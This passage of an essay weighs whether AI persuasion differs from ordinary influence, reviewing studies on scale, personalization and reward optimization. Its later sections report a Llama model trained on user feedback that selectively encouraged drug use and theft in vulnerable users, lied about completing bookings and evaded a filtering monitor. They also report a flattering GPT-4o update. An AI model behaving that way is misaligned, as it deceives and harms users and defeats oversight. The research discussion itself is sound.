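The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI models to the debaters' pace and limited their messages to about the debaters' length.

The researchers also trained 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness, about one point, was not statistically significant. They still trailed the full-speed AI by 4.1 points. The estimated difference between them and the slowed AI was zero, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

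The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants' suspicions that their partner was making things up were almost unrelated to how much was false. This counts against Mercier's view that people filter what they hear quite well.

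The evidence about claims is less direct than the result of slowing the AI down, because nobody assigned persuaders a number of facts to use. The slowed AI differed in both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People also waited a minute and a half for each of its replies, enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. The donation experiment had no slowed AI, so the reason for its result is more of a guess.

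Still, the AI in these results seems to persuade by the same means as people, which supports the continuity view. Among the human groups too, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and an AI that had to write like a debater did about as well as a debater.

The data suggest that the quantity of information has diminishing returns rather than a threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rises in a straight line when the number of claims is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of claims adds roughly the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and it added 4.2 points, or some 2.6 points per doubling. The thirtieth claim therefore adds less than the third. If there were a threshold, the claims that crossed it would add more than the earlier ones, as the last few cars do in a traffic jam.

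The AI's speed advantage is also partly due to its opponents having to type. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a debater could speak nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54, and a leaflet delivers all its words at once. The experiment slowed typing further because participants couldn't paste in prepared text or draft a reply while waiting. A debater who can speak quickly may still not have 37 facts ready, so the AI might also win face to face, though not necessarily by as much.

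### What a conversation costs

The case for a threshold is stronger when it concerns cost. The test drawn from the Supreme Court's decision on phone records is to name a limit that protected people only because exceeding it was expensive. Personal persuasion had such a limit. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time costs about £23. Ten minutes with each of Britain's roughly 54 million adults would cost about £1.3 billion and occupy 5,000 canvassers full time for a year, even with no waiting between conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report what their AI conversations cost, but a month of ChatGPT Plus costs $20, and the basic version is free.

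AI saves the persuader's time but not the listener's. Someone still has to give up ten minutes for each of the 54 million conversations, and most people turn canvassers away. Providers are in a better position than campaigners because their users open the app themselves, though an assistant helping with a spreadsheet usually isn't arguing for anything. A provider or a government could now attempt persuasion on a scale that was previously out of reach, but that doesn't show that people are already being influenced more than before.

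### What a small average shift can do

Even a weak influence can matter if it pushes a whole population the same way. Many traits roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people are near the average and few are far from it. In such a distribution, 2.3% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average. If everyone moves up by 0.1 standard deviations, which is too little for a friend to notice, people who were 1.9 above the old average now reach the same mark, and the share beyond it rises to 2.9%. That is about a quarter more people, or some 320,000 in a country with 54 million adults.

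A tenth of a standard deviation is a plausible effect size. It is at the low end of the shifts that the Chinese politics textbooks produced in students' opinions. If answers to Hackenburg's questions have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is only a guess, the 1.9-point effect that remained after several months would be 0.08 standard deviations. However, both figures describe changes in attitudes rather than values.

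The average shift alone is a poor guide to the extremes, because the share beyond the mark also depends on who moves and whether people become more alike. If a tenth of the population moved by a full standard deviation and the rest stayed put, the average would rise by the same 0.1, but the share beyond the mark would reach 3.6%. This could happen if AI mainly affected a few heavy users. If instead people became more alike as the average rose, so that the spread shrank by 5%, the mark would again be exactly two standard deviations away (1.9 ÷ 0.95 = 2), and the one-quarter increase in the share beyond it would disappear.

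Real thresholds may appear here, in institutions that depend on unusually committed people. Suppose the adults in a town of 20,000 come to care slightly less about tradition, again by 0.1 standard deviations. The number who care about it intensely falls from about 455 to 357. Some customs need a minimum number of people, as six bells need six ringers. If the intensely committed are the ones who ring the bells and run the Remembrance Day parade, some of these customs will carry on as before and others will stop altogether.

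### Scripture, soap operas and paid readers

Defenders of continuity will point out that AI is not the first influence to reach so many people. Christianity and Islam each have more adherents than ChatGPT has weekly users, and stories on Brazilian television changed how many children women had without being tailored to individual viewers. If reaching a whole population made an influence different in kind, that change would have happened many centuries before AI.

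Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, accept that people have always relied on experts and institutions to help them decide, but see a difference in pace and visibility. Print changed public opinion over generations and left a partial record, whereas AI may do so within years or even months, mostly in private conversations. Faster change leaves less time to develop safeguards comparable to libel laws and peer review. Scripture also usually reached people through a local priest or a parent, who could soften a passage or skip it. No one plays that role between an assistant and its users, though users create some variety by asking different things. These differences are good reasons to watch AI more closely than television, but they are differences in degree.

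Another reply is that people in the experiments had reasons to keep reading that they would lack elsewhere. Hackenburg's participants earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. Outside a study, most people would soon stop reading a 294-word message about planning law from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that such long conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that how often people encounter a message may matter more than how persuasive it is.

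This counts heavily against predictions that campaign chatbots will have a large effect nationwide. It counts less against similar predictions about assistants, because a woman who asks whether to leave her husband will read every word of the answer, though she may not follow it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use "delegation" only for cases in which someone bases an important decision on an AI's answer with little checking or thought of their own, and they say there isn't enough evidence yet to tell how common that is.

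### Can a society suffer harm if nobody is wronged?

The most philosophical reply is that reach doesn't make a message worse for the person who hears it. If an assistant gives Marian honest and balanced advice, she has no complaint when she learns that a million other people received it too. If none of them has a complaint either, it is hard to see what could be wrong with giving them all the same advice.

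In a hypothetical fishing town, the lifeboat needs 20 volunteers. Over a few years, several hundred residents ask an assistant whether they are taking on too much. It sets out both sides fairly, with a slight lean towards looking after oneself, and they are all content with what they decide. The crew falls from 23 to 17, the station closes, and the next winter a sailor drowns. Every conversation would do well on the tests that Marian's friend passed, but the sailor took part in none of them, and no single one closed the station.

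Many conversations can together cause harm even if none of them wronged the people in it, and that harm still falls on individuals. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite a similar result from economics, in which many decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm can end up worse off overall, even though it makes each one's decisions, taken separately, more accurate.

It is also possible that nobody would be worse off. Suppose the lean gradually made some way of life rare, such as the contemplative one, and everybody was satisfied with the lives they had instead. With fewer people to copy, each generation would have fewer chances to discover that life, but a child who never met a monk wouldn't miss being one. Whether this is a harm depends partly on whether variety is valuable in itself. A more practical worry, which Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno share, is that societies need people who think differently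 in order to solve problems and catch mistakes. That seems enough to count the loss as a harm, even if no individual could ever claim to have been harmed.

If "influence" means a single conversation, the lifeboat is a counterexample to the continuity view's fourth premise. The several hundred conversations together are open to an objection that doesn't apply to a grandmother who gives the same advice once. But that objection is about reach, so it would apply equally to a popular television series that persuaded the crew to stay at home.

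Scale also changes what we can reasonably ask of whoever is responsible. A neighbour who tells a tired volunteer to rest can't know that five others are hearing the same thing, but an AI provider can measure which way its assistant leans over millions of conversations and correct it. Similarly, British law requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with due impartiality, but doesn't require this of people talking in a pub.

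## Does personalization make the difference?

A broadcaster sends everyone the same programme, while a person in conversation can adapt what they say to the listener. AI assistants can do this for each of their users. Many critics of the continuity view think this personalization matters more than the number of people AI reaches.

### Three ways of fitting an answer to a person

A stored profile can give an assistant facts about the user before a conversation starts. Claude and ChatGPT both let people enter details such as their occupation, interests and values, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). If Marian had entered that she was a solicitor with two children, the first answer to her question about the partnership could have mentioned those details.

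An assistant can adapt to a user within a conversation without a profile of them. When Marian replies that she isn't worried about money, the assistant can stop discussing salary and ask about her weekends.

Claude and ChatGPT also store memories of their users. In October, Marian might get an answer that refers to what she wrote in March about her own father, who was never at home. *MERIT* (2026) describes how an agent built for persuasion could use such a memory over several years. The memory would record past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness, the strategies that worked on them, and the concessions they made. The design is for personas, profiles that stand in for users, so it illustrates what a developer could store rather than how real people would react.

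*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) calls these forms of personalization one-shot, session-level and longitudinal. All three existed before AI. Charities write to donors by name and mention their last gift, market traders watch customers' faces, and family doctors remember their patients' past illnesses.

### Is a new combination a new kind of thing?

The critics' argument is therefore about a combination, that of a priest's personal knowledge with a broadcaster's reach.

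To show that AI's combination of personal knowledge and reach adds something new, a critic needs to identify an effect that neither has on its own. Bleach and ammonia, for example, are both ordinary cleaning products, but they give off a poisonous gas when mixed. A clock radio, by contrast, only does what a separate clock and radio would do.

Knowing users personally may make AI so much more persuasive that a provider could influence millions of people as strongly as a close friend influences one. Experiments can test this. Another possibility is that people had some protection when those who knew them personally could not also reach millions, and that they lose it when one system can do both. This depends less on how persuasive AI is than on what users and outsiders can find out about it.

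### Six facts about an opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. In 600 ten-minute online debates, 900 Americans argued with GPT-4 or with each other about topics such as school uniforms, each taking a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, an opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

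With the six facts, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of bringing people closer to its side than a human opponent without them. In other words, when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from the humans in persuasiveness. Seeing the facts did not detectably help human debaters, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

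But the 81.2% comes from comparing GPT-4 with the facts to people without them, so it combines the effect of personalization with the effect of GPT-4. Isolating personalization requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was significant too, but they withdrew the claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). In the corrected estimate, the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a large benefit from personalization or none.

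*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a small benefit from personalization. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which personalized their arguments in one of three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second was to train models on conversations labelled with this kind of information and nine further facts, such as age and party. The most elaborate used another model to predict, from all of this information, which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade that person most.

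Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence, rather than just to be as persuasive as possible, added 2.29 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the average effect of personalization was roughly equal to the difference associated with one or two extra claims.

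In the same study, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This is some evidence that adapting within a conversation makes AI more persuasive, but a nine-minute conversation also has room for more facts than a short message, so the adaptation may have mattered less than these figures suggest.

### Five days with a memory

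*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effects of chatbot memory. On five consecutive days, 992 adults spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing their relationships with a chatbot. One group's chatbot kept no information from day to day. Another group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's chatbot received a description of the participant based on a long questionnaire.

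People noticed the personalization, but it made little difference to most of what the researchers measured. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate. They also found it more competent and more useful, whether or not it had any information about them. In a test of over-reliance, personalization didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions. The group whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), and the amount of personal information they disclosed grew faster. Both results come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so they need to be replicated.

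*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1,000 people who talked repeatedly with an AI that had a memory and about 1,000 whose AI had none. Akbulut and colleagues report that in this study, memory did not affect how appealing people found the AI or their social and emotional health, but made them more inclined to see the AI as a friend rather than a tool.

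Five days gives an assistant little time to get to know a user. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset for studying persuasion over time, covers 770 Italian adults who had one conversation a week for four weeks. An assistant that has helped someone through a divorce, two jobs and a parent's illness would have far more to draw on. These results are therefore evidence against a rapid effect of memory but provide little evidence about a slow one.

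### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. *Personalized to Persuade* describes three experiments on political chatbots in which personalization looked like the most effective strategy. When the researchers added a control group that got untailored answers, the advantage disappeared. Much the same happened to Salvi's result when personalized GPT-4 was compared with unpersonalized GPT-4 instead of with people.

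Whether people can reply to the AI matters as well. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT's messages were more effective when they suited the reader's personality, politics or moral outlook. Readers could not reply, so a profile was the only way to tailor the messages. In Hackenburg's and Akbulut's experiments, even the "unpersonalized" AI could respond to what people told it. A person who opposes a new railway because of the noise will usually say so within a minute, and after that a profile has less to add. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests instead that tailoring may help more in a conversation than in a single message. Salvi's experiment would have been good evidence for that, but its correction made it much weaker.

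The studies also measured different things. Matz and colleagues asked how persuasive people found the messages, among other questions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) distinguishes finding a message persuasive from changing one's attitude. It also cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what they gave to charity.

There are also few studies to compare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalization.

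### Policies and people's own lives

Almost all of these experiments measured attitudes or people's relationship with the AI. Rahman and colleagues measured values, and found that they shifted temporarily after conversations with assistants that had no profile of the user. So an assistant doesn't need stored personal information to shift people's priorities for a few minutes, but we don't know whether such information would make the shift larger or make it last.

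Hackenburg and colleagues told some of their models to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. Those models were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy. This seems to suggest that personalization wouldn't make the difference, but it is little evidence about attempts to change people's values, because moral reframing uses the listener's existing values to change an opinion.

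Knowing about a person may well matter more for changing their values than for changing their opinions about policy. The best arguments about a railway concern its cost and route, which are the same for everyone. Marian changed her priorities partly because her own children would soon leave home, and an argument that didn't mention them would have been weaker. If people usually reconsider their values because of facts about their own lives, an assistant that has those facts has an advantage that experiments on tax and transport policy would not detect. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat 0.43 points as an estimate of how much personalization can change values.

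### One side knows more

Friends learn about each other. Marian's friend knew about her children, and she knew about his divorce and his temper. An assistant may have a record of everything she has typed for two years, while she may not know what is in that record and knows little about how the assistant works or what its training rewarded. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, warns that systems can infer people's politics, health or sexual orientation from preferences that seem innocuous.

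Shen and colleagues had 1,035 participants each choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the researchers had secretly given the model a harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on AI or selling something. This roughly doubled the odds that people moved towards the belief that served the aim. The figure combines assistants that had a profile of the user with assistants that didn't, so it doesn't show whether personalization made a difference.

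In another part of the study, four AI models read the conversations and predicted how far each person's belief had moved. Giving the models each person's age, personality scores, moral values and life goals noticeably improved one model's predictions but barely improved the others'. If a detailed profile barely helps predict who will change their mind, it may not help much in persuading them either, though predicting the effect of a conversation is a different task from choosing the best argument.

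Unequal knowledge is also normal in therapy. A client may describe her worst fears to someone whose marital status she doesn't know. She accepts this because she knows what the therapist is for, and because a professional body can expel a therapist who exploits what she says. A priest hearing confession also learns far more than he tells, but the penitent can find out what the Church teaches, and the priest may never repeat what he hears, even to his bishop. Targeted advertising has fewer safeguards. The advertiser may know a great deal about the viewer, and the viewer often can't tell why he is seeing a particular advertisement, but he at least knows that somebody wants to sell him something.

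An assistant may learn as much about its users as a therapist would, while its provider has commercial interests, as an advertiser does. That gives users a reason to object even if the assistant is no more persuasive than a stranger, and in that sense its influence differs morally from a friend's advice. But the objection isn't unique to AI, since it would also apply to a salesman who pretended to be a counsellor. As a remedy, Gârbacea proposes that users should be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. If Marian read in her record that mentions of her children had worked well on her, they might work less well the next time.

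### Influence without witnesses

When a television series makes gangsters look glamorous, a newspaper critic can complain and a mother can argue with her son about it, because they have seen it too. If an AI assistant gradually persuades the son that loyalty is for fools, his mother may notice that he has changed, but neither she nor a critic can rebut the assistant's arguments without having seen them.

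Private influence is old, but until recently it was mostly small in scale, and anyone who wanted to influence millions of people usually had to do it in public. Personalization and reach together may remove that protection, which, like the limit on canvassing, depended mainly on cost.

The Catholic Church is the best counterexample. For centuries, priests across Europe gave private guidance to most of the population. But the Church's doctrine was public, and its guidance came from thousands of different priests, whose individual conversations a bishop couldn't overhear or correct. Priests had to keep confessions secret, so no central office could compare them and work out which advice was changing people most. An AI provider that stores its users' conversations can make that comparison.

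Therapists normally discuss their cases with a supervisor, so a second professional knows something about what happens in the sessions. Targeted advertising already reaches millions of people with messages that their neighbours don't see. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites evidence that AI-written political advertisements are slightly more persuasive when they match people's personality. The European Union has responded to hidden advertising by making the largest platforms keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry. A public archive of people's conversations with assistants would be intolerable, because it would expose the users as well as the AI.

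Users can show a conversation to anyone they like, and a written chat is easier to check than a friend's spoken advice. But users can't see how the assistant would have answered somebody else. An inspector who opens a new account can't see this either, because the account has no history to personalize from. Inspectors could create test accounts with invented users and months of conversation, but they would have to guess what kinds of users to invent.

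People may also ask fewer questions of anyone who could disagree with them. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, though they made that choice straight after the conversation. After five days in Akbulut's study, two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The group whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not, so more personalization doesn't always mean less contact with people. Because every group talked with a chatbot, it's hard to be sure the chatbots caused the decline.

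### Protection from the average

Personalization could also protect people's values. Developers usually train a model on the combined preferences of many raters. Gârbacea argues that this fits the model to an "average user" who doesn't exist. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like careful ones, everybody gets blunt answers. Models also tend to describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. A woman who believes she owes her parents a home in their old age might get advice about setting boundaries, unless the assistant takes her priorities into account.

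Bisin and Verdier's formula illustrates how much personalization could matter. In the earlier example, 20% of the population hold a minority faith, and both groups of parents pass on their outlook directly in 40% of cases. Suppose that assistants now provide a quarter of children's influence from outside the home, and that they all favour the majority. A minority child then takes on the faith with probability 0.49 instead of 0.52, and a majority child with probability 0.09 instead of 0.12. The minority shrinks from 20% to 17% in one generation. If each assistant supports the family's own outlook instead, a minority child keeps the faith with probability 0.64, and the minority stays at 20%.

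But fewer children change sides in either direction, so the group is safer while its members have less chance to discover they would prefer another way of life. Gârbacea accepts that personalization can lock people into their current values by making those values too comfortable. She recommends exposing users to diverse views, and adds that many people don't want to live in a bubble, which is a preference an assistant could learn.

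It is hard to say which parts of an answer an assistant can safely personalize. Gârbacea would let it adjust style, tone and emphasis freely, but would require safeguards on value-laden topics and keep facts the same for everyone. But emphasis doesn't belong with style, because the swimmer's assistant could influence her just by mentioning her brother before her training. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between GPT-4's personalized and ordinary arguments, and suspect that any advantage the personalized ones had came from which issues GPT-4 raised.

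An assistant also has to learn a person's values before it can protect them, and Rahman and colleagues point out that their results matter for systems that do this through conversation. If a ten-minute conversation makes someone temporarily rate ambition higher, an assistant that records her priorities at the end will store the shifted ratings. It might then tailor its advice to those ratings for months after her priorities had returned to normal. It would be safer to ask her before the conversation, ask again from time to time, and let her change the answers herself.

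## Does optimization toward a goal make the difference?

An AI assistant can use what it knows about a user to help her, flatter her or keep her talking. Which it does depends largely on what its training rewarded, such as high ratings or long conversations. Some critics think this optimization is the real difference between AI and ordinary culture, because a system rewarded when people react well can also earn more reward by changing the people.

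### How a system can gain by changing its user

Suppose a video app is trained on how satisfied its viewers are each evening, from 0 to 1. Ruth likes long documentaries, and the app has a few decent ones. If it shows her documentaries on two evenings, she scores each evening 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The app could instead show her clips of celebrities quarrelling. She only half enjoys them the first evening and scores it 0.4, but watching them gives her a taste for more. The app has thousands of these clips, so she scores the second evening 0.9. The total is 1.3, so an app that maximizes total satisfaction will show her the clips.

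The second evening of clips is worth only 0.2 by Ruth's original tastes. The clips then score 0.6 in total, and the documentaries still score 1.2. Ruth watches the same things in both calculations, and only the tastes used to value the second evening differ.

The app can lead Ruth to enjoy celebrity quarrels without anyone at the company wanting that. During training, it tries slightly different choices on many viewers, and some happen to make viewers easier to please. Training makes a choice more likely whenever high scores follow it, whether the scores rose because the app found a better video or because the viewer changed. After enough rounds, the app shows clips of celebrity quarrels to people like Ruth, although no line of its code refers to anyone's tastes. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of an online shop whose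 recommender learns to shift customers' preferences to increase sales, at the customers' expense, without anyone intending it. Finley's obsession with jazz could have started the same way.

This can happen only if the score counts people's later reactions and some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy. A site may have more material for one taste than for another, and people with a strong taste may watch more than people with mild and varied ones.

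### A model in which the person can change

Most formal models of AI behaviour give the person one fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for that person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the rule itself change. Their model has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
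- the possible cognitive states of the person, θ, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions open to the system, a
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function for each cognitive state, R_θ(s, a, s′).

The next cognitive state, θ′, depends on what the system does, so an action can change the standard used to judge later actions. "Cognitive state" is a much broader category than "value" in Schwartz's sense, since it also includes bad moods and false beliefs.

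In this model, a system influences someone if their cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. A goal creates an incentive to influence if every plan that best achieves it influences the person. Maximizing the satisfaction Ruth feels each evening creates such an incentive.

Which choice scores higher depends on the horizon, the number of evenings that count towards the score. If only one evening counts, the documentaries score 0.6 and the clips 0.4. Over ten evenings, the clips score 8.5 and the documentaries 6.0, though by Ruth's original tastes the clips are worth just 2.2. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with two possible sets of tastes, where the second can't change back to the first. If the changed person can be better satisfied on average, then changing them is the best plan over a long enough horizon, however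 low the score is at the start. Even if Ruth hated her first evening of clips so much that it scored −5, the clips would have the higher total by the twentieth evening.

A short horizon doesn't solve the problem, however. Clickbait raises tonight's score but makes people trust the site less, and a system that optimizes only tonight's score doesn't account for that loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

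### Eight answers to the question of whose tastes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means for a system to serve a person whose tastes can change. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming her tastes would have stayed the same without the app.

| Notion | Whose tastes judge each evening | Which plan wins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that evening | Clips | It pays to change her |
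| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Clips | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Documentaries | It holds her to old tastes she may have good reason to outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the app | Documentaries | It gives up on helping her develop further than she would have alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that evening, but the app may not alter how they develop | Documentaries | It may forbid nearly everything useful |
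| Myopic reward | Those she has that evening, ignoring all later ones | Documentaries | It allows clickbait and rules out planning |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Documentaries or nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Under final reward, the clips score highest as long as the changed Ruth rates her first evening of them above 0.3. That is likely, since she gave it 0.4 before she acquired the taste. The "UD" in the last row stands for unambiguous desirability, a test that a plan passes if it is rated at least as highly as not having the system under every set of tastes the person could end up with. Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one set of tastes without making it worse for another. The clips fail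 if the original Ruth would rather have spent both evenings with a book.

Most of the notions favour documentaries, but each goes wrong in some other case. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial tastes would urge him into poetry and then keep him there, miserable, for the sake of an ambition he no longer had. Judging by how his tastes would have developed naturally doesn't help, because if left alone he would have kept longing to be a poet.

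Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best plan will work in every case. In their main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see conspiracy material, but once converted he would always want to see it, so no plan is best by both standards. People's intuitions can also reverse when the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Ruth's numbers would also fit Daniel's path to loving jazz, yet hardly anyone thinks his friend wronged him. Most tests of legitimate value change depend on how the change came about, which the numbers leave out.

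This is a reason for doubt, not a proof. Carroll and colleagues point out that their model can't directly represent a wish to change, such as Daniel's wish to appreciate jazz, and a richer model might do better. They are also cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

Parents face the same puzzle. A mother who makes her son practise the violin is guessing what he will value as an adult, but she doesn't have to write down a formula, and she can change her mind when he cries. Training needs a formula, so a developer settles the question even without thinking about it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on engagement over time in effect maximize real-time reward, one of the two notions that favour the clips. They think the usual way of training assistants on people's ratings is close to the other, final reward,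 because raters judge a reply after it may already have influenced them.

### Evidence from simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the mechanism in 2022 on simulated viewers whose tastes changed according to a model from economics. A recommender trained on long-term engagement drove the viewers' tastes towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. On a measure of how far tastes had moved from their natural course, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the next-choice recommender, which did 40% worse than one with a penalty for shifting tastes. In the simulation, then, the incentive works as the theory predicts, provided people change as the model assumes. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice.

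Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied conversation rather than videos. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded it for doing so. It also claimed to have booked tickets when its attempts had failed.

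More disturbingly, the model learned to target harmful encouragement even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it. It learned to recognize those users from their descriptions, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

The remedies were disappointing. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking task, but the model being trained then learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

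Most of this differs from what happened to Ruth, because a simulated user who already wants drugs and rewards encouragement has not acquired a new taste. One task comes closer. Its simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up was unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, where the theory predicts more steering, but the training became unstable and harm did not increase noticeably. So even in simulation, they did not show a language model learning to change people gradually for a distant reward.

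### Evidence from real users

A few months later, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem by accident. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but a trial with a small number of users had gone well, so OpenAI released it.

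This is good evidence that training on approval can make a deployed assistant more flattering, though it rests on the company's own early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. Other evidence is less clear about causes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of it as observational. Models often become more agreeable after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains them on people's ratings, but earlier studies could seldom tell whether the ratings, the training method or both were responsible. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) attributes this to the question that raters answer. If they only say which of two replies is better, and agreeable replies tend to seem better, then training will reward agreement, and collecting more such ratings won't help. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the training so that agreement can't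 increase.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects people. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

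In one of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that didn't simply take their side. Those who had talked with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Because the experiment only compared the two models, it can't show how much of the difference came from the flattering model raising people's confidence and how much from the other lowering it. The study's 2025 preprint, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports that participants rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

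A provider that trains on ratings or return visits will therefore tend to reward flattery. But people favoured the flattering AI because it suited them as they already were. They became more confident as a by-product, and nobody tested whether this made them easier to please the next time. The results also cover only attitudes towards one quarrel, measured right after the conversation.

The best field evidence about recommenders comes from the social network X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed used X more (by 0.14 standard deviations) than those who kept the chronological one. Their opinions on policy and current events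 also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations, which is about as much as the Chinese politics textbooks moved students' views. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through the algorithm. This helps explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched algorithms off, found no change in political attitudes.

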